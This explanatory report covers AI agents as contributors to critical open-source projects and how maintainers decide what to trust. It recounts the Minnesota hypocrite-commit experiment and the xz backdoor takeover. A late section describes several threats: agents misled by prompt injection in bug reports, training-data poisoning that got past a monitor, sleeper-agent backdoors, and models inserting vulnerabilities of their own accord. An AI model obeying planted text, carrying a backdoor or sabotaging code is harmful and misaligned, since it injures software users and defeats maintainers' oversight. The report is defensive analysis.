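# AI agents as contributors to critical open-source software, and how maintainers decide what to trust

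## How code enters critical open-source software

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change under a public licence. Anyone may also propose a change, called a patch, by sending it to the project's maintainers for review. Maintainers are the few people in each project with authority to accept or refuse changes to all or part of it.

Large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that read and write text and code, now take part in this work. Some operate as AI agents, using tools a developer has given them to edit code, run tests and submit changes with little or no human help. In other cases, a person submits and takes responsibility for an AI-assisted patch, which an AI system has written in part or in full. Maintainers have to decide which of this code to trust. Whether they can still tell good changes from careless or hostile ones depends a good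 deal on how they did so before LLMs, and on how much those methods relied on code being slow to write.

### What makes a project critical

There is no official list of critical open-source projects. Anyone can copy open-source code without telling its authors, so nobody knows exactly who uses what, as Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School pointed out in BetaNews' *New study highlights the ongoing importance of open source* (2024). The article covers Census III, a study that measured how heavily companies rely on particular packages. By that standard, a project is critical when many organisations would be in trouble if it broke. The census also found that a handful of contributors develop much of the most widely used free software.

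The main example is the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones and most of the servers behind the internet, which manages memory, hardware and running programs. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that version 7.3, released on 18 October 2026, had 18,765 commits (single recorded changes, not counting merges) from 3,021 developers, 807 of them first-time contributors. A typical release in the 5.x series, which began in 2019, had about 13,000 commits, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*. Two weeks after 7.3 came out, the source code had 41.6 million lines, including blank lines and comments, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026).

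At the other end is libxml2, a library that programs use to read XML, a common format for structured data. Apple, Google and Microsoft all build it into their products. In 2025 its only maintainer was an unpaid volunteer, Nick Wellnhofer, who spent several hours a week on security reports (Brockmeier, *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy*, 2025). The project appeared to have received about $11,000 in donations, $10,000 of it from Google. Wellnhofer later left, and for a time the repository carried a notice that it was "foolish" to run untrusted data through the library (Linuxiac, *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down*). Two new developers then took over (Hackaday, *libxml2 Narrowly Avoids Becoming Unmaintained*, 2025).

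### A patch's route into the Linux kernel

Suppose a developer finds a bug in the driver for a wireless network card and writes a fix. Under the rules in *Submitting patches*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, each patch should make one logical change, and the author has to explain in plain English the problem, how it affects users and how the patch fixes it. A script checks the code's style. A file named MAINTAINERS lists who looks after each part of the kernel. The author emails the patch to the right maintainer and to that area's public mailing list, using plain text so that reviewers can quote individual lines in their replies.

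Other developers on the list read the patch and reply. Comments usually arrive within two or three weeks, and the author must answer them by changing the code or defending it. The author then sends a new version with a note of what changed, and sometimes further versions after that. Minor fixes can go through quickly, but large and disputed changes have taken years. Fixes for exploitable security bugs go first to a private address, and severe ones may stay off the public lists for a short time while distributors prepare an update.

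The kernel's developers divide it into subsystems, such as networking or memory management, and most have a maintainer who keeps a separate copy of the source, called a tree. If the wireless maintainer accepts the fix, it enters the wireless tree. It also appears in linux-next, a combined snapshot of what all the subsystems have ready for the next version, where testers look for conflicts. The networking maintainer pulls the wireless tree into the networking tree. Every two or three months, a "merge window" opens for about two weeks, during which the networking maintainer asks Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, to pull the networking tree into the main version, called the mainline. Only Torvalds can merge changes into the mainline.

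Version 2.6.38 of the Linux kernel, released in 2011, contained more than 9,500 patches, too many for one person to inspect. Torvalds picked 112 of them directly, just over 1 per cent. For the rest he relied mostly on the subsystem maintainers, who rely in turn on the maintainers below them. Kernel developers call this arrangement the "chain of trust", and it rarely has more than two or three links. Torvalds sometimes looks closely at the patches he receives, but the people who know a piece of code best are near the bottom of the chain. If they miss a bad patch, it may well be merged without anyone else reading it line by line.

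For six to ten weeks after the merge window, test versions come out roughly once a week, and Torvalds accepts almost nothing except fixes. Then the release goes out. A separate stable team carries important fixes back into versions already in use, but only after they are in the mainline. Most Linux installations run one of these stable kernels or a vendor's own variant, so the wireless fix, and any mistake in it, may reach far more people through this last step than through the release.

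### What the names on a patch certify

Every kernel patch ends with a few lines in which named people put something on record. The one that no patch can do without is Signed-off-by. With it, a person certifies the right to submit the patch under the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text that the kernel project introduced in 2004, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, a post from the company that hosts much of the world's open-source code. The signer declares one of three things:

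- I wrote the contribution, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- It builds on earlier work whose open-source licence lets me pass it on.
- Somebody who certified one of these gave it to me, and I have not modified it.

The signer also agrees that the project may indefinitely keep a public record of the contribution, including the signer's name. The project does not accept anonymous contributions. Each maintainer who passes the patch upwards adds another Signed-off-by line, so the list shows the patch's route from its author to Torvalds. These lines are the core of a patch's provenance, the record of who or what produced the code and how it reached the project.

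A reviewer who adds a Reviewed-by tag states that they have carried out a technical review, that the submitter has dealt with their questions satisfactorily, and that they know of no problem serious enough to keep the patch out. The reviewer expressly does not guarantee that the patch works. Acked-by is a looser sign of approval, often from a maintainer whose code the patch touches, and it may cover only the part of the patch that affects that code.

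Developers who sign the certificate do not promise that the code is correct, or even that they understand it. This mattered less when they had usually written the code themselves. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025), an article on the Linux news site LWN, describes a 2025 debate in which kernel developer Steve Rostedt proposed writing down that a sign-off also means the submitter understands the code and can fix it. Another developer, Michal Hocko, asked how maintainers could know whether AI-written code met the copyright conditions. Sasha Levin, who had proposed guidelines for AI tools in kernel work, answered that this is what the sign-off is for. Corbet did not find this very reassuring, because submitters cannot judge where a model's output came from any better than maintainers can.

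*AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it, and should disclose the tool in a separate Assisted-by line.

### Pull requests

Most projects are smaller than the kernel and many use GitHub, where a patch arrives as a pull request. The author makes the change in a copy of the project and asks, through a web page, for the project to take it in. *Pull* here means much the same as when Torvalds pulls a tree, but the person asking may be a complete stranger. As *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) puts the division of labour, outside authors propose changes, and maintainers with privileged access merge or reject them.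 ("AI slop" is maintainers' term for low-quality AI output that somebody submitted without checking it properly.)

Discussion, code and automatic test results are on one page, and merging takes a click. Contributors don't need to find the right mailing list or learn how to format a patch for email. A small project also has no chain of trees above the person who merges. The kernel's layers may not catch everything, but a patch spends weeks in other people's hands before a release. In a library with one maintainer, that maintainer may be the only person who reviews a change.

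### AI as author, reviewer and bug reporter

AI systems now do three different jobs in this process, and each puts a different demand on maintainers.

An AI system acts as an author when it writes the patch. The debate of 2025 began after Levin gave a talk about a kernel patch that an LLM had generated, which the maintainer who accepted it had not known. A year later, LLM-generated patches were routine. Vaughan-Nichols reported an estimate by Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, that between a third and a half of the 648 patches in one of the two batches for Linux 7.3 "seem like AI-driven low-priority fixes, cleanups and clarifications". This is one maintainer's impression, and it is uncertain because a patch does not always show how its author made it.

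An AI reviewer reads a patch that someone else has written and comments on it. Kicinski's fellow networking maintainers use several leading models this way, and kernel developers also have the AI reviewer Sashiko. Bad comments take time to read even if a maintainer ignores them, and a reassuring comment may lead a tired maintainer to check the patch less carefully.

An AI system acting as a bug reporter searches code that is already in the project. In August 2026, Torvalds attributed the unusual number of late fixes in Linux 7.2 to reviews by various AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, however, ended the project's cash rewards for security bugs after AI-generated reports multiplied, each of which took hours to check, as GitHub recounts. The same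 tool can find a bug and then write the patch for it.

### What maintainers have relied on

Maintainers have always judged a patch by its code, how much effort it took, whether its author could answer questions, and what that author had done before. They have ultimately relied on their own understanding of the change.

The effort of contributing to a project used to filter out most people who did not care about it. In the days of mailing lists, GitHub's Ashley Wolf writes, a newcomer had to subscribe, read along for a while, learn the customs, format the patch correctly and explain why it mattered. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, connect this with signalling theory, which deals with how people judge a quality they cannot see from a cue they can. Such a cue separates serious people from the rest only as long as it takes the rest more effort to produce. A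 tidy patch with a clear description and tests used to meet that condition. An LLM can now produce all of it in seconds for anyone, so careful and careless authors submit work that looks alike, while reviewing it takes about as long as before.

Wolf points out that the old filter also kept out people with something to offer, and many projects worked hard to lower the barrier long before LLMs existed. It never kept out all the junk, either. Al Viro, a veteran kernel developer, complained in the 2025 debate about people who had spent years sending in machine-generated patches they did not understand, and called LLMs "a force multiplier" for them.

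Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the Linux kernel's documentation and writes for LWN, has described a newcomer who sent a large set of machine-generated patches to fill in the memory-management documentation. A few reviewers asked sharp questions, and more than a week later nobody had answered them. Corbet wrote on social media that getting a patch accepted is partly an "are you serious?" test, and that somebody who had written that many pages by hand would at least have tried to defend them. The lack of a reply did eventually show that the submitter wasn't serious, but only after reviewers had read the patches and thought up questions. The effort of writing patches by hand used to screen out such submitters before reviewers had to do that work.

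Questioning the submitter therefore matters more now. Viro's rule was that, whatever a patch's origin, "there must be somebody able to handle active questioning" about it. David Hildenbrand, a memory-management developer, feared that contributors would paste such questions into the tool that had written the patch. Corbet had heard of this happening to other maintainers but had not, as far as he knew, encountered it himself. If it spreads, a fluent answer will be weaker evidence that the contributor understands the patch. Still, many people who use an LLM understand what they are submitting. Willy Tarreau, another long-time kernel developer, argued in a comment under Corbet's article that, as long as submitters can discuss the change, projects can hardly demand more from those who had help from an AI assistant than from those who had help from a colleague.

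A track record takes time to acquire. Maintainers give more weight to a Reviewed-by line from someone they know to be thorough, and the chain of trust depends on people who have worked together for years. A track record also helps maintainers judge whether the author will still be around to fix the code when it breaks. But many contributors have hardly any record. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors made up 49 per cent of the contributors to popular GitHub projects and wrote less than 2 per cent of the commits. Code that takes little effort to produce could also make track records less reliable, because a newcomer can now collect a string of small, correct, accepted fixes without learning much about the project. Other developers would still need years to get to know that person.

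The remaining check is a maintainer who reads the change and understands it. AI-written code makes this harder, partly because it looks finished. In *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how projects govern AI contributions, maintainers describe polished patches that come with their own tests and still do the wrong thing. Even a correct patch can be hard to review if nobody explains the reasons behind it. The number of patches is also a problem. A project's review capacity, the amount of proposed code its reviewers can examine properly in a given time, grows only as fast as the project finds and trains reviewers, unless AI can do part of the reading. Kicinski's networking maintainers already use AI for that, but Kicinski still wrote, "We are completely overwhelmed, of course," adding that "the LLMs can only do so much."

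## Two human attempts to get past review: the Minnesota patches and xz

Two cases tested maintainers' checks before AI agents were writing patches. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the Linux kernel several patches that were meant to contain hidden bugs, to see whether reviewers would notice. From 2021 to 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan did useful work on xz, a compression package on nearly every Linux system, became one of its two maintainers, and then planted a backdoor in it (code that gives someone hidden access). Gaining a maintainer's trust took Jia Tan much longer than the researchers' attempt to get bugs past a reviewer, but it got much further.

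### The Minnesota experiment

In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu asked whether an attacker could deliberately introduce a flaw through what they called a "hypocrite commit". Such a patch looks like an improvement because it repairs something minor, but it also supplies the missing piece of a more serious flaw. They assumed that the attacker was a stranger to the project who could send only small fixes, and that the maintainers were honest but short of time.

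Much of the paper is about past bugs. Wu and Lu took a common type of memory error and compared the cases that kernel reviewers had blocked since 2015 with those that got into the kernel. Reviewers caught 57 per cent of the baseline group and 19 per cent of the kind that was hardest to spot. Wu and Lu thought the true rates were lower, because nobody had yet found all the bugs that got in.

For the experiment, Wu and Lu prepared three patches, each less than five lines long, to send from a made-up email account. They described their plan in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (2020). As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they would reveal the bug, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and supply a correct one. They reported that the maintainers had agreed not to go ahead in all three cases. A reader could easily conclude from this that reviewers had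 approved all three patches.

### What the reviewers did

The mailing-list records are rather different. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of ten kernel developers, reviewed them in its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021). It counted five patches, sent under the names George Acosta and James Bond. According to the researchers, one was an ordinary fix sent under a false name by mistake. Another was meant to contain a bug, but the researchers had misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked, and the patch was correct. The maintainer accepted it into the kernel. The Board could not see why the paper had described it as faulty.

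The other three patches did contain bugs. The first got a reply after seven hours, and maintainers quickly rejected it. It copied an earlier bad patch that was so well known it had inspired a conference talk. A reviewer replied to the second within five hours, said it was wrong and suggested a fix. The driver's maintainer replied to the third after six days, also found it incorrect and proposed a better approach.

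The Board concluded that developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch and that the review process had worked as intended. Its members were judging their own community's reviewers, but the emails are public and Lu confirmed the findings on behalf of the university team. However, according to LWN's coverage, quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, maintainers sometimes rejected the patches for reasons other than the planted bugs. A reviewer who rejects a patch for another fault still keeps the bug out, but might not do so next time.

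Three patches are also a very small sample. If reviewers missed a third of all such patches, they would still catch all three about 30 per cent of the time. Wu and Lu pointed out that a real attacker could keep trying.

The false names had mixed success. Developers realised during one of the reviews that "James Bond" was not a real contributor, so the maintainer who received the ordinary fix ignored it. But more than two weeks after that discovery, another maintainer was still explaining to "James Bond" how to correct a different patch, so the warning had apparently not reached everyone. The Board mentions no suspicion of the less famous name, "George Acosta".

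Kernel developers and readers of LWN disagreed about how much intent matters. Corbet concluded in *An update on the UMN affair* (2021) that without a more careful process, the kernel would keep getting bugs and it would hardly matter whether people had planted them. PengZheng (2021), a reader who quoted this passage, objected that deliberate flaws could be much harder to find. Al Viro challenged another commenter to show evidence that a malicious bug is easier to catch than an innocent one. The Minnesota patches can't settle the matter because there were too few of them and at least one was not very cunning.

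### The ban and the second look

The Minnesota group sent nothing for seven months after the experiment. On 6 April 2021 it sent five more patches. They were poor, and many developers assumed they were another trick. On 20 April Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, asked the other developers to reject everything from the university and began a review of all its earlier work.

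The researchers protested that the new patches were honest, and the Board soon said that they appeared to be. In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader complained that Kroah-Hartman had assumed the patches were in bad faith without knowing that they were. Another replied that patches of such low quality were indistinguishable from bad faith. On that view, a maintainer looking only at the code could not have told careless contributors from hostile ones. Kroah-Hartman assumed bad faith because members of the same group had lied before, and in this instance he was wrong.

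The re-review covered 435 commits and took more than 80 developers, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. The Board's report gives the results:

| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed or removed | 25 |
| In code that the kernel no longer contained | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
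| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

So about one in seven of these patches was already faulty when maintainers accepted it. The university maintained that its researchers had sent all of their earlier patches in good faith, and the Board did not find otherwise. Reviewers stopped the experiment's three bad patches, which came from strangers, but over several years they accepted about sixty faulty ones from people who were trying to help. Not every faulty patch is a security hole, but the accepted patches are probably better evidence of how kernel review works than the experiment is.

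Kroah-Hartman's removals also went through review. Ted Ts'o, a Board member, explained in a comment on the LWN article that Kroah-Hartman dropped a removal whenever developers found the original patch sound. The Board asked the university to have an experienced developer check patches before sending them, and warned that unchecked patches would get "a chilly reception". On 9 May Kees Cook, another Board member, accepted the researchers' apology and thanked them for their earlier bug fixes.

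### The ethical objection

Objections to the study had begun months before the ban. Lu shared the paper's abstract on Twitter in November 2020, after a leading security conference had accepted the paper. Four security researchers then sent the conference's chairs a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, complaining that the study had experimented on human subjects, namely open-source developers. One of the four later explained on LWN that harm to human subjects includes wasted time. Such research needs the subjects' informed consent or, in very limited cases, close oversight by an independent committee, and the researchers cannot decide for themselves that their work is harmless.

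Wu and Lu replied in December that their work was not human research because they had studied a process, not individuals, and had collected no personal information. They said they had not asked the university's ethics board beforehand because they had not thought it necessary. When they did ask, the board agreed with them and issued an exemption. They apologised for taking up maintainers' time but said they had not found a better way to do the study.

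The Board took the waste of reviewers' time seriously. The reviewer who suggested corrections to "George Acosta" thought they were teaching a beginner, but never got a reply. The Board found it especially hurtful that an educational institution had done this.

Wu and Lu withdrew the paper in April 2021. In their letter to the conference, they admitted that they should have first asked the community's leaders to approve the study's goals and methods (Wu and Lu, 2021). Some readers still thought the outrage was excessive. One, writing on LWN, compared the study to the fake phishing emails that employers send to their own staff. Another replied that someone senior approves those emails. The same arrangement could work for the kernel, provided that the people who approve a test don't review its patches.

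### How Jia Tan came to run xz

Lasse Collin had worked on xz and its predecessor without pay since 2005. Jia Tan sent the project a first, trivial patch on 29 October 2021. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes the later patches as apparently fine, even in retrospect. Collin had accepted four of Jia Tan's patches by April 2022.

Someone called Jigar Kumar then complained on the mailing list that patches took years. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan, who had been helping off the list, might have a bigger role in future. In June Kumar wrote that nothing would happen until there was a new maintainer and that Collin had lost interest. Collin replied that he had not, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz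 was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand part of the work to somebody else. On 29 June Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

Neither Kumar nor Ens appeared on the list again. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved never turned up anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks somebody probably invented these people to push Collin into giving up control. The pressure must have been hard to resist because the complaints were partly true. The project was slow, the one person running it was tired, and a capable volunteer was available.

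The handover took more than a year and a half, in small steps:

- **November 2022:** Collin had bug reports sent to Jia Tan as well as to himself.
- **December 2022:** Jia Tan merged changes directly into the project.
- **January 2023:** Collin built his last release before the attack.
- **March 2023:** Jia Tan built a release for the first time, and two days later changed the settings of Google's automated testing service so that it would send bugs in xz to Jia Tan.
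- **January 2024:** Jia Tan moved the project's web page to a site under their own control.

Each of these would be normal when a new maintainer takes over.

On 20 March 2024 Collin also proposed listing Jia Tan alongside himself as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant any harm. But if the attack had gone unnoticed, Jia Tan could have entered the kernel's chain of trust on Collin's recommendation.

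### The backdoor and its discovery

Jia Tan added the hidden code in late February 2024 and published it in version 5.6.0. One part of the backdoor was in the release archives, the packaged copies that Linux distributions use, but not in the public repository. The right to build releases mattered because someone who had read every change in the repository would have missed that part.

Next, the distributions had to adopt the new version. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer about it and later asked Ubuntu to take it. Someone using the name "Hans Jansen" asked Debian to update, and several other unknown people supported the request, much as in 2022.

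Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time on machines running a development version of Debian, and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting errors. A login attempt that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, writes that he first suspected someone had tampered with Debian's copy of xz, then traced the problem to the xz project itself. He told Debian and other distributors privately on 28 March and published a warning the next day.

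Freund considered whether somebody had broken into Jia Tan's computer, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had been discussing supposed fixes for the errors on several mailing lists. By then the backdoored versions had reached mainly pre-release systems, including the Fedora 40 beta.

Freund, by his own account "not a security researcher", was not reviewing xz when he found the backdoor. He found it because it caused a slowdown, which a better-written backdoor might have avoided. In *Half a Second*, a book about the case, Mastronardi (2026) reports that nobody has identified the person or people behind it.

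### Deceiving a reviewer and earning commit rights

Wu and Lu's imagined attacker had to persuade a maintainer to accept each patch. Jia Tan started out that way but later gained commit rights, which let a person change the project's code directly. The Intercept (2024) noted that Jia Tan could then add code without Collin's approval. A maintainer deciding whether to grant these rights has to judge the person as well as the code, mostly from the person's past work.

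After the attack, Collin went through Jia Tan's commits one by one and judged nearly all of them sound. The criticisms in his notes, which he published on Tukaani, the project's website, are mostly the kind one makes of a keen colleague. He wrote of some additions he considered useless, "He kept insisting on them so eventually I gave in." One mistake reached the main version because Collin's comments in their chat came slightly too late, so at least some changes were no longer waiting for his approval.

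Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), said that purging the malicious files from xz would have meant dropping eight commits. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) also counted eight malicious commits and found that the rest looked like normal practice. Each accepted patch was evidence that Jia Tan was competent and reliable, but not of what Jia Tan planned to do later.

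Trust of this kind can also weaken ordinary review. In February 2024 a change by Jia Tan contained a stray full stop that disabled a security feature. The records name Collin as the committer, and his notes report no sign that such entries were forged, so he probably read the change and missed the full stop. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) describes a possible earlier case from November 2021, when Jia Tan submitted a patch to another project, libarchive, that replaced a function with a less secure one. The project accepted the patch without noticing anything suspicious, when Jia Tan had hardly any track record. The paper treats any link between the patch and the xz attack as uncertain.

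The slow route took Jia Tan more than two years, though accounts run by AI agents may be able to build a record much faster. It also creates a lot of work for the project, because once a trusted contributor turns out to be hostile, somebody has to check everything they ever touched. Collin finished his notes and put out clean releases on 29 May 2024, two months after the discovery.

### Approaches to other projects

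On 15 April 2024, two weeks after Freund's warning, two foundations that support open-source projects reported that xz might not be an isolated case. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) described a "credible takeover attempt" at the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript software. A council there had received a series of suspicious emails. The sender wanted to be made a maintainer of a popular project so that they could "address any critical vulnerabilities", according to Fortune (2024). The foundation did not name the project.

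OpenJS staff saw a similar pattern in two other JavaScript projects, which the foundation did not host, and reported their concerns to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, according to ITPro's *Fears over copycat XZ-style attacks mount as open source devs targeted*. The warning signs they listed included friendly but aggressive and persistent pursuit of a maintainer. By that description, these people were in much more of a hurry than Jia Tan, who left the complaining to others. The public accounts do not establish who they were or whether they were connected to xz.

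Nobody can tell from these two cases how often such attempts succeed, because the known attempts are only the ones that somebody noticed. The xz attack came to light only because Freund investigated a half-second delay. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, nobody had tried to search other projects automatically for behaviour like Jia Tan's. Such a search would also struggle to detect an attacker who has not yet done anything wrong. Until February 2024, Jia Tan's visible record was mostly that of a helpful volunteer who had taken over a neglected project.

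## Ways an AI contributor could let harmful code in

Jia Tan planned to harm xz's users. The Minnesota researchers also got about sixty faulty patches into the kernel over several years, apparently without meaning to. AI contributors could do harm deliberately or by accident, and in some ways that have no close human equivalent. For example, an agent may obey instructions a stranger left in a bug report, or a model may have learned something from its training data that its developer never noticed.

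| Route | Who means harm | What it takes | Main safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes at high volume | Nobody | The ability to send patches | Tests and human review | Observed |
| A person running many agents | That person | Accounts with a good record | Caution in granting commit rights | Observed with human labour (xz); argued for agents |
| An agent misled by hostile text | Whoever wrote the text | Somewhere to post it | Limits on what the agent may do | Demonstrated by researchers |
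| A model corrupted in training | Whoever supplied the data | Data that a developer will use | The developer's screening and testing | Laboratory, on small models |
| A model with aims of its own | The model | Permission to edit code | The developer's testing and monitoring, then review | Laboratory simulations |
| An AI reviewer that misses what the AI author missed | Nobody, necessarily | A project that relies on AI review | A different kind of check | Partly measured |

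### Honest mistakes at high volume

LLMs make mistakes, as people do, and they can write far more code. *Unreliable in Practice?*, a 2026 study of errors in LLM-generated code, examined 86,726 pieces of code, written by seven models, that either would not compile or failed when run. Even the largest models often made simple mistakes. The study collected only failures, so it doesn't measure how often the models fail. A compiler or an automatic test will usually catch errors like these. Code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing is harder to catch, and a project needs reviewers to find it.

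AI agents may give reviewers much more code to read. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic, its developer, was merging into its products in 2026. A typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic sells these tools and pays people to look after the code they produce, but even a fraction of that increase could be more than a volunteer project can review.

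For example, a reviewer who can properly examine 10 patches a week can keep up with 8 a week and still have some room for a busy week. If 12 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 2 a week and reaches 104 patches after a year, which is more than ten weeks' work.

Delays start before arrivals reach the review capacity of 10 patches a week. The simplest mathematical model of a queue assumes that patches arrive at random and that some take much longer to review than others. In that model, the average time in weeks from arrival to decision is 1 divided by the gap between weekly capacity and weekly arrivals, which gives half a week at 8 arrivals, one week at 9 and two weeks at 9.5. Going from 8 to 9.5 arrivals, an increase of less than a fifth, makes the average wait four times as long.

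A reviewer who has time for 10 patches a week but gets 12 can let the backlog grow, reject two unread, or spend a sixth less time on each. Spending less time on each is the most likely of the three to let flaws in, but it's tempting because it disappoints nobody.

In a second illustrative example, a project receives 1,000 changes, of which 5 per cent, or 50, have a serious flaw. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of these, so 10 get through. Then the number of changes rises to 3,000, and the reviewers, now hurried, catch only 70 per cent of the flawed ones. Of the 150 flawed changes, 45 get through. If the reviewers had still caught 80 per cent, 30 would have got through, so volume accounts for 20 of the additional 35 and haste for the other 15.

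To keep the number of missed flaws at 10, the reviewers would have to catch about 93 per cent of flaws while doing three times the work. Better code could also keep it at 10, but if reviewers caught 70 per cent of flaws, the share of flawed changes would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. These figures are invented, and a real project could do worse. About one in seven of the re-examined Minnesota patches was faulty, though perhaps not seriously.

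### A person running many agents

An attacker like the person or group behind Jia Tan, the account used in the xz attack, needs accounts that seem to belong to different people. At least one must have a record good enough to earn a maintainer's trust. The xz attack took years of skilled work. Agents could do much of that work, including making small, useful fixes, replying politely to reviewers, and even posting complaints as supposed users. The attacker could then try to gain trust in several projects at once and would need to succeed in only one.

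An attacker can also improve the odds by sending many bad patches. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of bad patches, a single one has a 20 per cent chance of getting in. If the attacker sends ten and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The attacker would probably do less well in practice, because each patch that a reviewer catches may alert other maintainers, although the warning about "James Bond" did not reach everyone working on the kernel.

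Reviewing each patch should stop some harmful code, but it can't stop someone who submits only good patches until they have commit rights. How a project grants those rights is therefore the more important safeguard. If agents make it easy to build a good record, maintainers will have to rely more on knowing the person, which would be hard on honest newcomers.

In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described people who had misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and concluded that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. The report covers cyberattacks generally, so applying its conclusion to the slow process of earning a maintainer's trust is an inference, though a plausible one.

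### An agent misled by hostile text

An LLM receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it does not always distinguish between them. If a bug report or web page contains something worded like an instruction, an agent that reads it may follow the instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection and have demonstrated it since 2022.

The attacker only needs to post something where the agent will read it. This is easy in open source, because people with no standing in the project can post to public bug trackers. The person running the agent may be honest and have contributed for years, so the maintainer would see nothing suspicious in their track record.

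The harm depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent can only propose patches, a reviewer may still catch a bad one. A maintainer's own agent might be able to merge code or publish a release without anyone else seeing the change first. Developers train their models to ignore planted instructions, but this doesn't always work. It is safer to require a person's approval before an agent that reads strangers' text can change anything important.

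AI reviewers have the same weakness, since the patch they are reading is itself text from a stranger.

### A model corrupted through its training data

An attacker could also target a model that many contributors use. Developers train LLMs on huge amounts of text and code, much of it public. An attacker who got the right data into the training set might plant a backdoor in the model, so that it behaves well except under conditions the attacker chose. Contributors who used the model could then submit flawed code to many projects in good faith.

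Maintainers can't inspect a model's training data, so they rely mainly on the model's developers, who screen the data and test the finished model. Two studies from late 2026 found weaknesses in the screening.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to produce training data that would make a small experimental model misaligned, so that it behaved in ways its developers would object to. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, succeeded. The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage. An outside attacker would not normally be able to practise against the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences.

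In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a batch of data can have no visible effect by itself and still create a backdoor when mixed with harmless data. In one experiment, they used 5,000 lists of numbers from a model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but the prompts used to generate them all included the name Michael. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, never answered in German after training on these lists alone. When the researchers added 100,000 lists generated without the German instruction, from prompts with other names or no name, the trained model answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

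The researchers suggest that the model could not separate the name from the task in the first batch because the two always appeared together, and that the ordinary lists supplied the contrast. When they kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned, the effect peaked at 58.7 per cent with 30 per cent poisoned data and disappeared when all the data was poisoned. A developer who tested a suspicious batch on its own could therefore wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

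Answering Michael in German would do little harm in a software project, but Clarke and colleagues also trained models on examples of cheating at tasks, each with a particular prompt attached. Adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent, while the rate under a normal prompt did not change. These were small models, and the experiments did not test whether a model would write flawed code. Clean data was not always needed, since another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from 100,000 training examples without any.

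Further training may not remove such a habit. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to be secretly malicious and found that some of the deception survived their best efforts at safety training. In a more encouraging follow-up, a fairly simple measurement of a model's internal activity could detect when the model was about to misbehave. Maintainers can't make that measurement on a patch, so they have to find the flaw in the code.

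### A model that pursues aims of its own

An AI model could sabotage a project even if nobody has tampered with it or given it bad instructions. It would deliberately harm the people it is supposed to help while appearing to do ordinary work. To do this, it would need permission to write code that other people will use, and coding agents are meant to write such code.

In October 2025, Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not fully negligible". It reached much the same conclusion in its February 2026 report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to NDTV, Anthropic also warned in that report that models which write large amounts of critical code for AI developers or governments might use the opportunity to insert security vulnerabilities. In August 2026, the company raised its estimate from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI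 risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

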